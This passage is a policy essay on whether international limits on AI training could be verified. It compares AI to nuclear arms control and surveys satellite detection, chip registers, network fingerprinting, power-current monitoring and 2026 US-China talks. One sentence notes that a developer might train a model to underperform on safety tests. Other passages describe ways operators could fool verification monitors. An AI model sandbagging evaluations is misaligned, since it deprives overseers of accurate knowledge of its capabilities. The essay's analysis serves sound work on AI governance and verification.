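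The political change seems to have come first. Coe and Vaynman describe an August 1986 Politburo meeting about inspecting conventional forces in Europe. Sergei Akhromeev, the head of the General Staff, objected that foreigners would discover how weak and disorganised the Soviet divisions were and "see all that shame". The political members overruled him. Eduard Shevardnadze, the foreign minister, wrote in his memoirs that Soviet resistance to inspection had been "basically an effort to hide our weaknesses and inadequacies".

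Coe and Vaynman take this as evidence for their theory, since Soviet leaders had decided that inspection was less dangerous than they had thought. It also supports the pretext view, this time on the Soviet side, because a new leadership no longer trusted its generals to say which secrets mattered, although the bases and the secrets were the same as before. Shevardnadze, however, was a reformer and had reason to make the generals look foolish. Some shameful facts are also dangerous to reveal. In 1932 the British Admiralty resisted inspection because its stocks of war material had fallen so low that the country's safety depended on keeping this secret.

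Shevardnadze's judgement cannot be assumed to hold for the 1950s. In 1955 the Soviet Union protected its few warheads by hiding them. By 1987 it had thousands that could survive an attack, and satellites had already photographed most of its bases, so open access had become much less dangerous, despite what the generals said.

Better technology was therefore not enough, as the test ban had already shown. The X-ray scanner was useful because Gorbachev had already decided to let inspectors in. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* makes the general point that both sides have to be open to a deal before it matters how they would enforce one. New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* describes a 2026 book in which Vaynman, who co-wrote the trade-off theory, argues that uncertainty after a change of leader or social unrest can make arms control possible.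 The Soviet concessions of 1955 and 1986 both came within about two years of a new leader taking over.

The clearest sign of whether a government's demand for inspection is sincere may be how it responds when the other side begins to accept it. In 1955 the United States withdrew the terms that Moscow had accepted and offered inspection flights with no disarmament attached. In 1987 it also retreated from its own demand, but it substituted narrower inspections that could still verify compliance, and it signed the INF Treaty. The test-ban talks never reached this point, since Washington held out for seven inspections and Moscow offered only three.

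## Which limits on AI development could be checked?

Engineers are now trying to find a way for a government to show that it is not training a forbidden AI model while keeping its other computing secret. The X-ray scanner at the Soviet missile factory served a similar purpose for missiles.

Training produces a model by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well on the training examples. Running the finished model to answer questions is called inference. Developers do both on specialised chips and measure the amount of calculation, or compute, in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ (three trillion trillion) FLOP to train. Most proposals count chips in "H100-equivalents", after a chip made by the American company Nvidia that can do one to two thousand trillion operations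 a second.

How hard a limit is to check depends on where the evidence is. Satellites can detect a very large data centre, and only a few companies can make the chips it needs. Inspectors can check the size and purpose of a training run, the use of a finished model and the results of a safety test only with help from whoever runs the computers. Research into better training methods and training on a few dozen chips, or on many small groups of chips far apart, leave very little evidence. Nobody has a reliable way to check a ban on any of these.

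### What outsiders can see

Chips turn their electricity into heat, so a big data centre is recognisable by its cooling equipment. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) finds that smaller data centres are harder to recognise this way. Ten thousand H100-equivalents draw about 10 megawatts and need cooling towers or large chillers, which look odd on a building of only 2,000 square metres. A thousand need the kind of chiller found on a hotel or supermarket. A hundred fit in a shipping container with ordinary air conditioning.

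The table shows how long a training run would take at each of these sizes. The times are based on each chip performing about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, roughly half its top speed, and leave out the losses from linking many chips together.

| H100-equivalents | What shows from outside | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Large site, heavy power supply, often press reports | 3 hours | 12 days |
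| 10,000 | Cooling towers or large chillers on a small building | 28 hours | 4 months |
| 1,000 | Chillers like a hotel's | 12 days | 3 years |
| 100 | A container with air conditioning | 4 months | 32 years |
| 16 | Nothing distinctive | 2 years | 200 years |

Satellites could therefore help a great deal in checking a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, because a site small enough to escape detection would need years to exceed it. They could do little to check a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, which a thousand chips could exceed in under two weeks.

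The evidence for the 10-megawatt boundary is thin. It comes mainly from one program for classifying satellite images, which found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed the four below it. Intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites. A government trying to hide a site may also be able to hide a larger one than the table suggests, and Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could rule out a hidden facility of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Electricity records help less, because a foreign government needs the utility's cooperation to see them, and smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power day and night.

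Chip manufacturing is easier to monitor. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory used with them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. For at least the next few years, a secret factory for advanced chips would be much harder to set up than the secret uranium mines that worried the consultants of 1946.

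Monitoring the factories does not cover chips already sold. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them but has identified the buildings for only 15 percent. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work would still leave about a million chips unaccounted for.

### A draft with numbers in it

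The most detailed proposal for limits is Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues that an AI smarter than people at every mental task would probably cause human extinction. Their draft treaty, led by the United States and China, would set these limits:

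- No training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, and no further training of existing models above 10²³.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, training only with approved methods and the written consent of American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- No oversight below 10²² FLOP.
- Every group of chips above 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, in a declared and monitored facility.

Sixteen chips need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP but two years to reach 10²⁴, so the owner of an unmonitored cluster could not easily do a banned run. Scher and colleagues call the figures their best guesses. Other proposals put the ban at 10²⁵ or 10²⁷ FLOP, while the draft's limit is low enough that training DeepSeek-V3 would have exceeded it.

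This draft would let inspectors from either country veto a training run. Short-notice inspections would need the approval of an Executive Council, initially the United States and China, which decides by consensus. As that article is written, each government could block an inspection of its own territory, as the Soviet Union wanted to do in 1958.

### Methods that need the operator's help

A limit at 10²⁴ FLOP needs more than satellites. Researchers have proposed several ways for an operator to prove what its chips are doing.

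| Method | What a rival would learn | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Where the chips are and how many | Proposals, plus incomplete public estimates |
| Mechanisms built into chips | Little by design, but a hidden back door could reveal much more | Basic features in some leading chips, not proven against a hostile state |
| Network monitoring | Coded fingerprints of the traffic, and perhaps its volume | A published design, no device |
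| Power measurement | When chips are busy, and with what kind of work | Laboratory tests |
| Recomputing samples | Pass or fail, if the security holds | No neutral data centre, exact replay unsolved |
| Inspectors | Layout, equipment and anything they overhear | Usable now, but slow and labour-intensive |
| Interviews | What researchers know, including trade secrets | Usable now, reliability uncertain |

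**Chip registers.** Under the draft treaty, each government would have 120 days to list its larger clusters, with the location, type, number and serial numbers of the chips. It would update the list every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Inspectors would check the list against the chips in the racks.

The list would also show a rival which sites to attack. Scher and colleagues count this as an advantage, because chips in known places are easier to "strike in a crisis of confidence", which should deter cheating. Khrushchev had objected to Open Skies because of a similar risk. The United States and the Soviet Union eventually accepted that risk and exchanged the locations of their missile bases, but by then such openness had become much less dangerous.

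**Mechanisms built into chips.** Some leading chips already offer "confidential computing", which keeps data encrypted while the chip works on it. The chip also signs a statement of which code it is running, using a secret key that the manufacturer built in. A verifier can check the signature without seeing the data. Other designs would make a chip stop working unless somebody renewed its licence.

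A government would have to trust the chip, but it can't examine an advanced chip's whole structure without destroying it. The Chinese government would have reason to suspect an American chip with a remote switch. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years to develop mechanisms that could withstand a competent state, and they saw no significant progress in the year after that estimate was published. Manufacturers would then need more time to replace or refit the chips already in use.

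**Network monitoring.** *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device that sits on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. It calculates a hash, a short string of characters that acts as a fingerprint, of everything that passes. The same data always gives the same hash, but nobody can practically work out the data from the hash. The verifier keeps the hashes and the operator keeps the data. Later the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the operator has to produce the matching data inside a secure facility, where a computer checks it against the declared work.

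Each side also has to trust the device. Glass splitters would copy the light signal that carries the hashes, so the operator could confirm that the verifier was receiving nothing else. The device would rewrite the parts of each data packet where an operator might hide a message, and even out the timing between packets.

The sampling works far better than it could have in the test-ban talks, because computers can check thousands of records, whereas each visit to a Soviet valley would have taken a separate expedition. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 random checks have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one false record, however many records there are, but that chance falls to about 0.3 percent if only one record in a million is false.

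The device is meant to stop the results of hidden training from leaving the building, but it would not stop the training itself. It depends on guards or cameras to make sure there is no other cable. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration model in a few months.

**Power measurement.** Training and inference draw current in different patterns. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026), published in November, describes a test in which a sensor coil around the supply cable recorded one Nvidia H200 chip for 23.4 hours. A statistical model learned the current patterns of permitted work and flagged anything different. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in the 8.8 hours when only permitted work was running.

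Two tests earlier in 2026 instead used classifiers trained on examples of forbidden work. The classifiers recognised training 97 or 98 percent of the time, but one detected a disguised form that was not among its examples only 43 percent of the time. Kimpson's approach needs no examples of cheating. That is an advantage because new ways of cheating can appear, as in 1959, when the Berkner Panel had to deal with a trick that the experts of 1958 had not considered.

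The false alarms matter more than they seem to. At that rate, 100,000 chips would set off about 270,000 alarms a day. A verifier could ignore isolated ones, because a big training run uses thousands of chips at once, but a patient operator could then train on a few chips at a time. (A rate based on a single alarm is also very uncertain.)

Another weakness of the approach is that the verifier has to record the permitted work on the operator's own chips. If the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the monitor will treat training as permitted. Kimpson added 18 five-second samples of training to the 340 samples that set the alarm level, and the monitor then missed every instance of one kind of hidden training and showed no sign of a fault. Such tampering would be harder to notice than swapped wires in a seismograph. The test also used only one chip, a small model and no opponent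 who adapted to the monitor.

**Recomputing samples.** An operator could declare the code, the data and the result of each stretch of training. The verifier would choose some stretches at random and rerun them to see whether the results matched. But the same AI calculation does not always give exactly the same result, so the verifier would have to tolerate small differences, and an operator could hide information in them.

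The operator would also have to hand over its most valuable secrets for the rerun. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes a neutral data centre that the governments would build and guard together. Data would go in encrypted, and only a verdict would come out. Hashes made earlier would prove that the operator had brought the real data. A safety test could work the same way, with the developer supplying a secret model and the other government a secret set of questions. A building that held both countries' best models would be a major target for spies, and the paper lists a plan for securing one among the research still to be done.

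Even perfect security would not make safety tests reliable. A developer might train a model to do badly on a test, and nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before it exists. Scher and colleagues therefore proposed limiting compute, although they would have preferred to limit capabilities.

They also think it is much easier to check that nobody is training a new model than to check that an existing one isn't doing dangerous work. Training in 2025 required much more traffic between chips than inference did, so slow cables between chips could prevent training while still allowing inference. Telling harmless questions from dangerous ones, however, requires looking at what people ask the model.

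**Inspectors and interviews.** *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of the methods, rates site inspections as usable now. They can't provide continuous monitoring, however, and the strictest kind of audit involves short-notice visits and destructive tests on sample chips, which the researchers who defined it call "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". The consultants' worry about inspectors who know too little also applies to AI, since an inspector checking training code may have to recognise a method he has never seen.

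The draft treaty would also let American and Chinese officials interview each other's AI researchers, with someone from the researcher's own government present to prevent misconduct. That person's presence might also discourage frank answers. Harack and colleagues think such methods can start quickly but are too unreliable for an agreement to depend on them alone.

### How near is a working system?

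Baker (2023) made an early case for optimism in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finding no known major failure in the strongest monitoring system for each of three types of treaty: those against the spread of nuclear weapons, those limiting American and Soviet arsenals, and test bans. Baker concluded that, with preparation, the foreseeable problems for AI would be no worse than ones governments had already managed. That preparation meant developing ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and starting with a limited system that governments could strengthen quickly.

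That conclusion covers only training on thousands of specialised chips, which is the easiest case. The weaker nuclear systems failed most often by missing sites that a government had not declared, and Iraq came close to building a bomb while inspectors were visiting its declared sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that finding undeclared sites would also be the first part of an AI agreement to fail.

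Harack and colleagues, writing for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative in July 2025, made deliberately pessimistic assumptions: that developers could spread training across distant data centres with little loss, that training methods might improve fast, that armies and intelligence agencies would use AI for secret work, and that treaties might have to cover that work. They still concluded that governments could verify rules on data-centre computing after about five years of serious effort, or perhaps less, though they could not yet verify an agreement signed now. Devices outside the chip, such as network monitors, might take only months to develop, while new mechanisms inside chips might take several years. Harack and colleagues were much more doubtful about verifying rules on AI in weapons.

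The forecast seems reasonable for data centres that the verifier knows about. But if training can move to small sites, somebody has to find them, and the report relies on satellites and spies to catch false declarations. The forecast also depends on people doing the work, and *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) described those working on the technology in August 2026 as a small group of engineers.

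*Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey whose writer claims no expertise, reports that tools for checking what AI chips are running were still not ready to use at the start of December 2026. A pause in training would therefore probably mean shutting data centres down and checking them with inspectors and satellites. A shutdown is the easiest limit to verify, because inspectors can see whether a building has power far more easily than they can see what its chips are calculating. The newer tools would let permitted work continue.

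### Small training runs and research

The draft treaty's limit of 16 chips would be very hard to enforce against a government that wanted to cheat. Scher and colleagues are unsure whether a site of 1,000 chips could be located, and think it may become quite difficult below 100. Gaming chips are a further problem, because people own them everywhere and the most powerful are nearly as capable as specialised chips. Negotiators could leave out small training runs, as the 1963 test ban left out underground tests, but that would be safe only while small runs produced weak models.

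Research is harder still to check, because developing a better training method doesn't require a building that satellites could spot. The draft would ban research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. The authorities would rely on interviews, informers, employment records and auditors inside companies. Inspectors might also notice an unfamiliar method in an approved training run. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute, which makes monitoring them conceivable. They point to a centre founded in 1994 that paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful work. But those scientists had mostly worked for one state, while AI researchers work for private companies in many countries. A government running a secret project would also employ its own people and keep them away from interviewers.

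### How a threshold loses force

A limit on compute can restrain AI ability only while research is slow to reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability. Scher and colleagues use an estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues that this requirement falls threefold each year. At that rate, matching a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take 10²⁶ ÷ 3³, or about 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, after three years. If the requirement fell sixfold each year, it would take 10²⁶ ÷ 6³, or about 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP.

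Ho's group found that the requirement halved about every 8 months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months, which means a yearly gain of between 1.8 and 5.3 times. The sixfold case is slightly above that range. Their data covered language models up to 2023, so the rate may be different now.

| Yearly gain | FLOP needed after one year | FLOP needed after three years | Chips for a four-month run after three years |
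|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 5.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 1,700 |
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 370 |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 4.6 × 10²³ | 46 |

Today the same four-month run would need 10,000 chips, which would fill about the smallest site that satellites reliably find. In three years the hardware for it might fit in one or a few containers. Better chips would reduce the space needed further.

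If governments lowered the limit every year to keep up, the draft's ban at 10²⁴ FLOP would have to fall to 3.7 × 10²² after three years at the threefold rate, and 16 unmonitored chips could do that much in under a month. The limit on chips would also have to fall, to a number so small that nobody knows how to find them. During the test-ban talks, by contrast, time helped the verifiers, because seismographs improved and the power of a one-kiloton bomb did not change.

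Progress is also uneven. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself cut the compute needed for a given level of performance about sevenfold, which is nearly two years of progress at the average rate. If a secret laboratory made a similar advance, it could make a threshold obsolete before other governments knew about the advance.

This matters a great deal for a limit meant to keep a particular dangerous ability out of everyone's reach, but less for one meant only to identify the biggest projects. Those projects will probably keep using enormous data centres, because a developer who finds a more efficient method can use it to train a better model with the same chips.

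Scher and colleagues conclude that without a ban on research, no tolerable system of verification would last more than a few years. The limits that inspectors can check would therefore depend in the long run on the research ban, which is the hardest to check. An imperfect ban could still be useful. If it cut the yearly gain in training efficiency from 3 times to 1.5 times, the number of chips needed for a given training run would take nearly six years to fall from 10,000 to 1,000, instead of about two. Governments could measure the slowdown in published research but not in a rival's secret work.

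## Is verification the binding constraint on AI agreements?

Satellites could already do much of the work of checking a limit on the largest data centres, but nobody has a reliable way to check small training runs or research. It is natural to conclude that verification is the binding constraint on an AI agreement, meaning the one obstacle whose removal would let the agreement go through. The argument from the nuclear record has three steps:

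1. Rivals will not give up something valuable unless each can see whether the other is cheating.
2. Seeing that takes more access than either will grant.
3. So they will agree only to limits that outsiders can check without entering the country, or to limits in places where neither has much to lose.

### Promises nobody can check

The behavior of the United States mostly fit the argument. It would not give up its bombs before controls were working or agree to ban underground tests without inspectors. But it stopped underground tests without a treaty during the moratorium of 1958 to 1961, and as far as anyone knows nobody cheated. The usual reply is that the moratorium was not binding.

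The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is a harder case, because it is permanent and has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and secretly expanded its programme, as President Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. The United States, which had renounced its own biological weapons in 1969, was willing to sign because it thought such weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal. So governments do make promises that nobody can check when they think a cheat would gain little.

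President Trump met the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. A foreign government could not easily tell whether an officer or a program had ordered a strike.

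The agreement was probably easy to reach because it did not restrict competition over AI. Frudd (2026), in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*, quotes Bessent treating the AI race as a separate matter and saying, "We must stay ahead."

### What visitors could take home

The amount of access a government will grant can change. Moscow's long refusal to admit inspectors is the best evidence that rivals will not grant enough access, but Moscow reversed that refusal in 1986, either because its secrets had lost their value or because its new leaders judged them differently.

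Visitors to an AI laboratory could do more damage than visitors to a missile base. An inspector could not carry off a Soviet missile, but one who read a company's training code might remember an idea that had taken years to find, and one who reached the weights could copy the whole model. On the other hand, a trusted monitoring device might report only "pass" or "fail", which an American team searching a Soviet valley could never have done. The access problem could therefore turn out much easier or much harder than the nuclear one, and nobody has finished the engineering needed to find out.

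As far as is publicly known, neither Washington nor Beijing has asked the other for such access, so neither has refused it. Some developers have offered access themselves. In September Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, called for a slower pace in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The first step he proposed was to place outside evaluators inside the companies, according to the news agency ANI. Anthropic committed to this on its own, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match it.

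Such evaluators are easier to admit than a rival's officials, but Beijing might not believe them, for the same reason. Khrushchev raised this difficulty in 1961, when he told the columnist Walter Lippmann that there were neutral countries but no neutral men.

### Limits that outsiders can see

The 1963 treaty, the SALT agreement of 1972 and the Antarctic Treaty all fit the conclusion that states will accept only visible or unimportant limits. The INF Treaty of 1987 does not, because it put American inspectors at the gate of a Soviet missile factory. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 does not fit either, because it requires members without nuclear weapons to admit international inspectors to their nuclear plants. But those members had promised not to build the bomb, and the treaty does not require the five nuclear powers it recognises to admit any inspectors. An AI agreement on that pattern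 would exempt the United States and China, the two countries that matter most, from inspection.

Being able to see violations was also not enough to produce an agreement. Khrushchev refused a ban on visible tests in 1961 and 1962 before accepting one in 1963. The same seems to be true of AI so far. Satellites could do most of the checking for a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP on training runs, but the public accounts of the American and Chinese talks in 2026 mention no limit on training. If checking were the only obstacle, somebody should have proposed a limit this easy to check by now.

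The best argument that verification is the binding constraint is that leaders do not propose agreements their advisers say they can't check. In August 1958 Eisenhower offered to negotiate a test ban the day after the Conference of Experts finished its report on how to monitor one. The experts' estimates proved too optimistic, but without them he might not have made the offer. American and Chinese scientists have not produced a comparable report on monitoring an AI agreement.

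### How AI differs from the bomb

A government that wanted to stop testing in the 1950s could order its own laboratories to do so. In the United States, private companies develop the most advanced AI, so Washington would have to bind them by law and inspect them itself before it could promise anything to Beijing. But private development also means more people could reveal a violation, because company researchers change employers and talk to journalists, whereas Soviet bomb designers lived in closed towns.

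AI also earns money, so limits on it could cost companies sales, which a test ban did not. After the Shenzhen summit, Frudd reports, Trump said he was open to "reasonable" rules, though "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". The closest nuclear parallel is atomic power, but in 1946 its value was mostly a forecast.

Software is easy to copy. DeepSeek published the weights of DeepSeek-V3, which fit on one ordinary hard drive, and no inspector can recall the copies. A limit on training therefore does nothing about models that people already have or that a spy steals later. Running a large model for many users still takes a lot of chips, so stealing a model is not quite like stealing a bomb.

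Checking is easier now than in 1946 because the rivals have more contact. American officials then knew so little about Soviet bomb work that they thought it was many years from success. In 2026 Trump and Xi met three times by November, and Nvidia could sell its H200 chips in China under licence. Washington restricts better chips and, according to TechRadar, has now limited Chinese firms' use of chips in data centres abroad. Even so, an inspector arriving in China would know much more than one arriving in the Soviet Union in 1946, though mostly about companies and less about any secret government project.

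There is also no agreed sign of danger from AI. After the Castle Bravo test in 1954, anyone could understand what fallout was. VOA quotes Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who finds it "hard to imagine" people keeping control of systems a thousand times more capable than they are. In the same month, Trump called the technology "almost completely good". Both men were talking about things that have not happened yet, so neither can point to physical evidence like the fallout from Castle Bravo.

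The most serious difference may be that more AI capability might always bring a further advantage, whereas by 1963 ten extra warheads hardly mattered to either superpower. In November Trump said that "whoever wins SI wins", where "SI" stands for "super intelligence", his administration's preferred term for artificial intelligence.

Coe and Vaynman's condition for a lasting agreement can show the effect of that belief. The first row below is the earlier example, in which secret work costs 2 points and has a 10 percent chance of success in a year. The other rows change only the prize and the saving.

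| Value of the prize | Saving from the agreement | Yearly chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 20 | 27% |
| 200 | 20 | 88% |
| Above about 221 | 20 | Even certain detection is not enough |
| 221 | 60 | 26% |

When the prize is large enough, a one-in-ten chance of winning it is worth more than everything the cheater could lose, so inspection cannot deter cheating. But if both governments came to believe that an AI race might end in disaster, avoiding the race would be worth far more to them, and modest checking would again be enough. The numbers are invented, but they show that the amount of verification an agreement needs depends on what governments believe about the prize and the danger.

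### Three kinds of agreement

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a body for AI that resembles the Atomic Development Authority of 1946. Member states would create a single consortium to develop advanced AI and ban everyone else from doing so. This would simplify verification in the way the consultants of 1946 had hoped, because any large training run outside the consortium would be a violation, whatever its purpose. Verification would still miss research and runs on small or hidden groups of chips.

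The consortium would also be less safe than the Authority. Baruch thought a government that seized an atomic plant might need a year to make a bomb, which would give other governments time to respond. A government that seized one of the consortium's data centres would have the chips at once, and perhaps the model weights. The larger problem is political. Washington would have to close or buy out the work of its most valuable companies, and the proposal does not address whether governments would agree to that.

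An alternative is to ban a technology before anyone has it, as the twelve governments did with Antarctic bases. In 1967 the superpowers also agreed not to put nuclear weapons into orbit, where neither had any. Scher and colleagues propose such a ban on superintelligence. In November, Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

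Nobody has a superintelligence to give up, so in that sense it is still early enough for a ban. But any missile launcher in Antarctica was plainly a violation, whereas a data centre can do permitted and forbidden work on the same chips. The draft treaty therefore needs inspectors in American and Chinese buildings from the start, while the Antarctic Treaty was acceptable partly because it didn't require inspections on its members' home territory. The ban would also miss secret research that could lead to superintelligence on fewer chips, and governments might already disagree about whether a powerful new model fell under the ban.

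The least demanding kind of agreement would ban only what outsiders can see or what a narrow check can reveal. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes a way to check rules on training runs that use large numbers of specialised chips, without checking consumer devices. Baker's case for optimism covers the same large runs. An agreement limited to these runs would not cover small runs, research or the use of finished models, just as the 1963 treaty did not cover underground tests.

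That omission mattered little in 1963, because a bomb tested underground was not much more dangerous than one tested in the air. With AI, the activities an agreement permits could become the dangerous ones as training methods improve. A ban on visible activity would still slow the companies with the biggest data centres, which lead AI development.

### Talks and pledges in 2026

| Date | Step | What the parties promised | Who would check |
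|---|---|---|---|
| 12 September | Amodei's essay | Anthropic to admit outside evaluators; he also asked companies and governments to coordinate | The evaluators, at companies that admit them |
| 25 September | American and Chinese statements | A dialogue on AI, and a channel for reporting incidents | Nobody, as there is no limit to check |
| 29 September | White House accord | Six companies to set up internal controls and outside audits | An auditor that each company hires |
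| 19 November | Shenzhen summit | Humans to be involved in military decisions | Neither government has said |

Amodei asked for three steps, ending with global cooperation. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that Altman and Elon Musk backed him. Trump answered that the United States could not let China take the lead. Verification might meet that objection, because a president who could see that Chinese companies had slowed down would have less reason to fear falling behind. It would not address Trump's worry about losing trillions of dollars. General Taylor's doubts about the test ban in 1963 had the same two parts, and better instruments could have answered only one.

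The White House accord covers Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Nvidia, and Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. Each company is to monitor its models during training and use, and have an internal team test those controls. An outside auditor then also examines the controls, and a committee of the company's board receives the reports. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord has no common auditor or single testing method. Two companies could therefore pass quite different audits, and a foreign government could learn little from either.

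On 3 December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Some checking is therefore planned, but there is no limit on what the companies may build. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Washington could check its own companies without anybody else's consent, so the obstacle here is a lack of willingness.

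The talks with China began inside the trade negotiations. Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September and kept American chip export controls out of it. Beijing had not yet replied when Stanciuc reported the proposal in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). China's commerce ministry then said that the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

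The presidents approved both the dialogue and the alert channel that week. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) states that the purpose of the dialogue is to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "by November 2026". The Chinese text, which ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints beside it, uses "in November 2026". The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) interpreted the date as referring to the Shenzhen summit.

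The exchange took place if the presidents' discussion of AI in Shenzhen counts as one. There, Xi asked for closer coordination to keep AI under human control, as The Straits Times' *China’s Xi says US should do ‘right thing’ on Taiwan* (2026) reports. Officials were due to hold the dialogue itself on 27 November, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News, but in early December public reports had not made clear whether they met.

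Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). They would also warn each other directly of serious incidents. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the warning channel or what would follow an alert.

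The closest precedent for an AI alert channel is the hotline between Washington and Moscow, which the two governments agreed on in June 1963, weeks before the test ban treaty. It limited no weapons, so nobody needed to verify it. An AI alert channel has one weakness that verification could address, which is that a government might hide an embarrassing incident. But neither side gives up anything by relying on the channel, so a missed warning would leave them no worse off than they are now.

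Trump has spoken both for and against limits on AI. After Shenzhen he said that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", according to Frudd. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) quotes him as saying at the summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology. The two remarks are compatible if he means a deal with Xi and no wider treaty. But in September he had ruled out putting on any "brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), which leaves little for such a deal to limit.

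### Willingness or checking?

Those who think willingness is the binding constraint have the stronger case about 2026. The American and Chinese talks fit Perry World House's point that openness to a deal comes first, and they resemble the 1955 talks as Evangelista describes them. Ansari was also complaining about a lack of willingness when she asked how many more warnings from leading scientists lawmakers would need before they acted.

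Gilad Abiri, writing in the Chinese magazine Caixin on 24 November, proposed that the US and Chinese governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Each government could enforce such duties on its own companies, so foreign inspectors would be unnecessary at first. If the two governments can't agree even on these duties, verification is unlikely to be the reason.

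People who think verification is the binding constraint can reply that governments are unwilling to make agreements partly because verification is poor. Coe and Vaynman argue that domestic suspicion is hard to overcome because the inspections that would ease it are themselves dangerous. A president who fears that China would cheat would refuse a deal anyway, so he has no reason to argue with his companies about profits. The engineers building monitoring devices expect that an American or Chinese leader will one day want a limit and ask whether anyone can enforce it. A leader frightened by an accident would probably not wait the five years that Harack and colleagues allow for the work.

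Better verification devices would remove one reason for refusing a limit, and they may have to exist before a leader will propose one. But they would not change how much Trump or Xi thinks there is to win. Neither government has publicly asked the other to limit its training runs, so no such proposal has yet failed over verification. Verification would quickly become an obstacle if they tried to limit anything smaller than the largest data centres.
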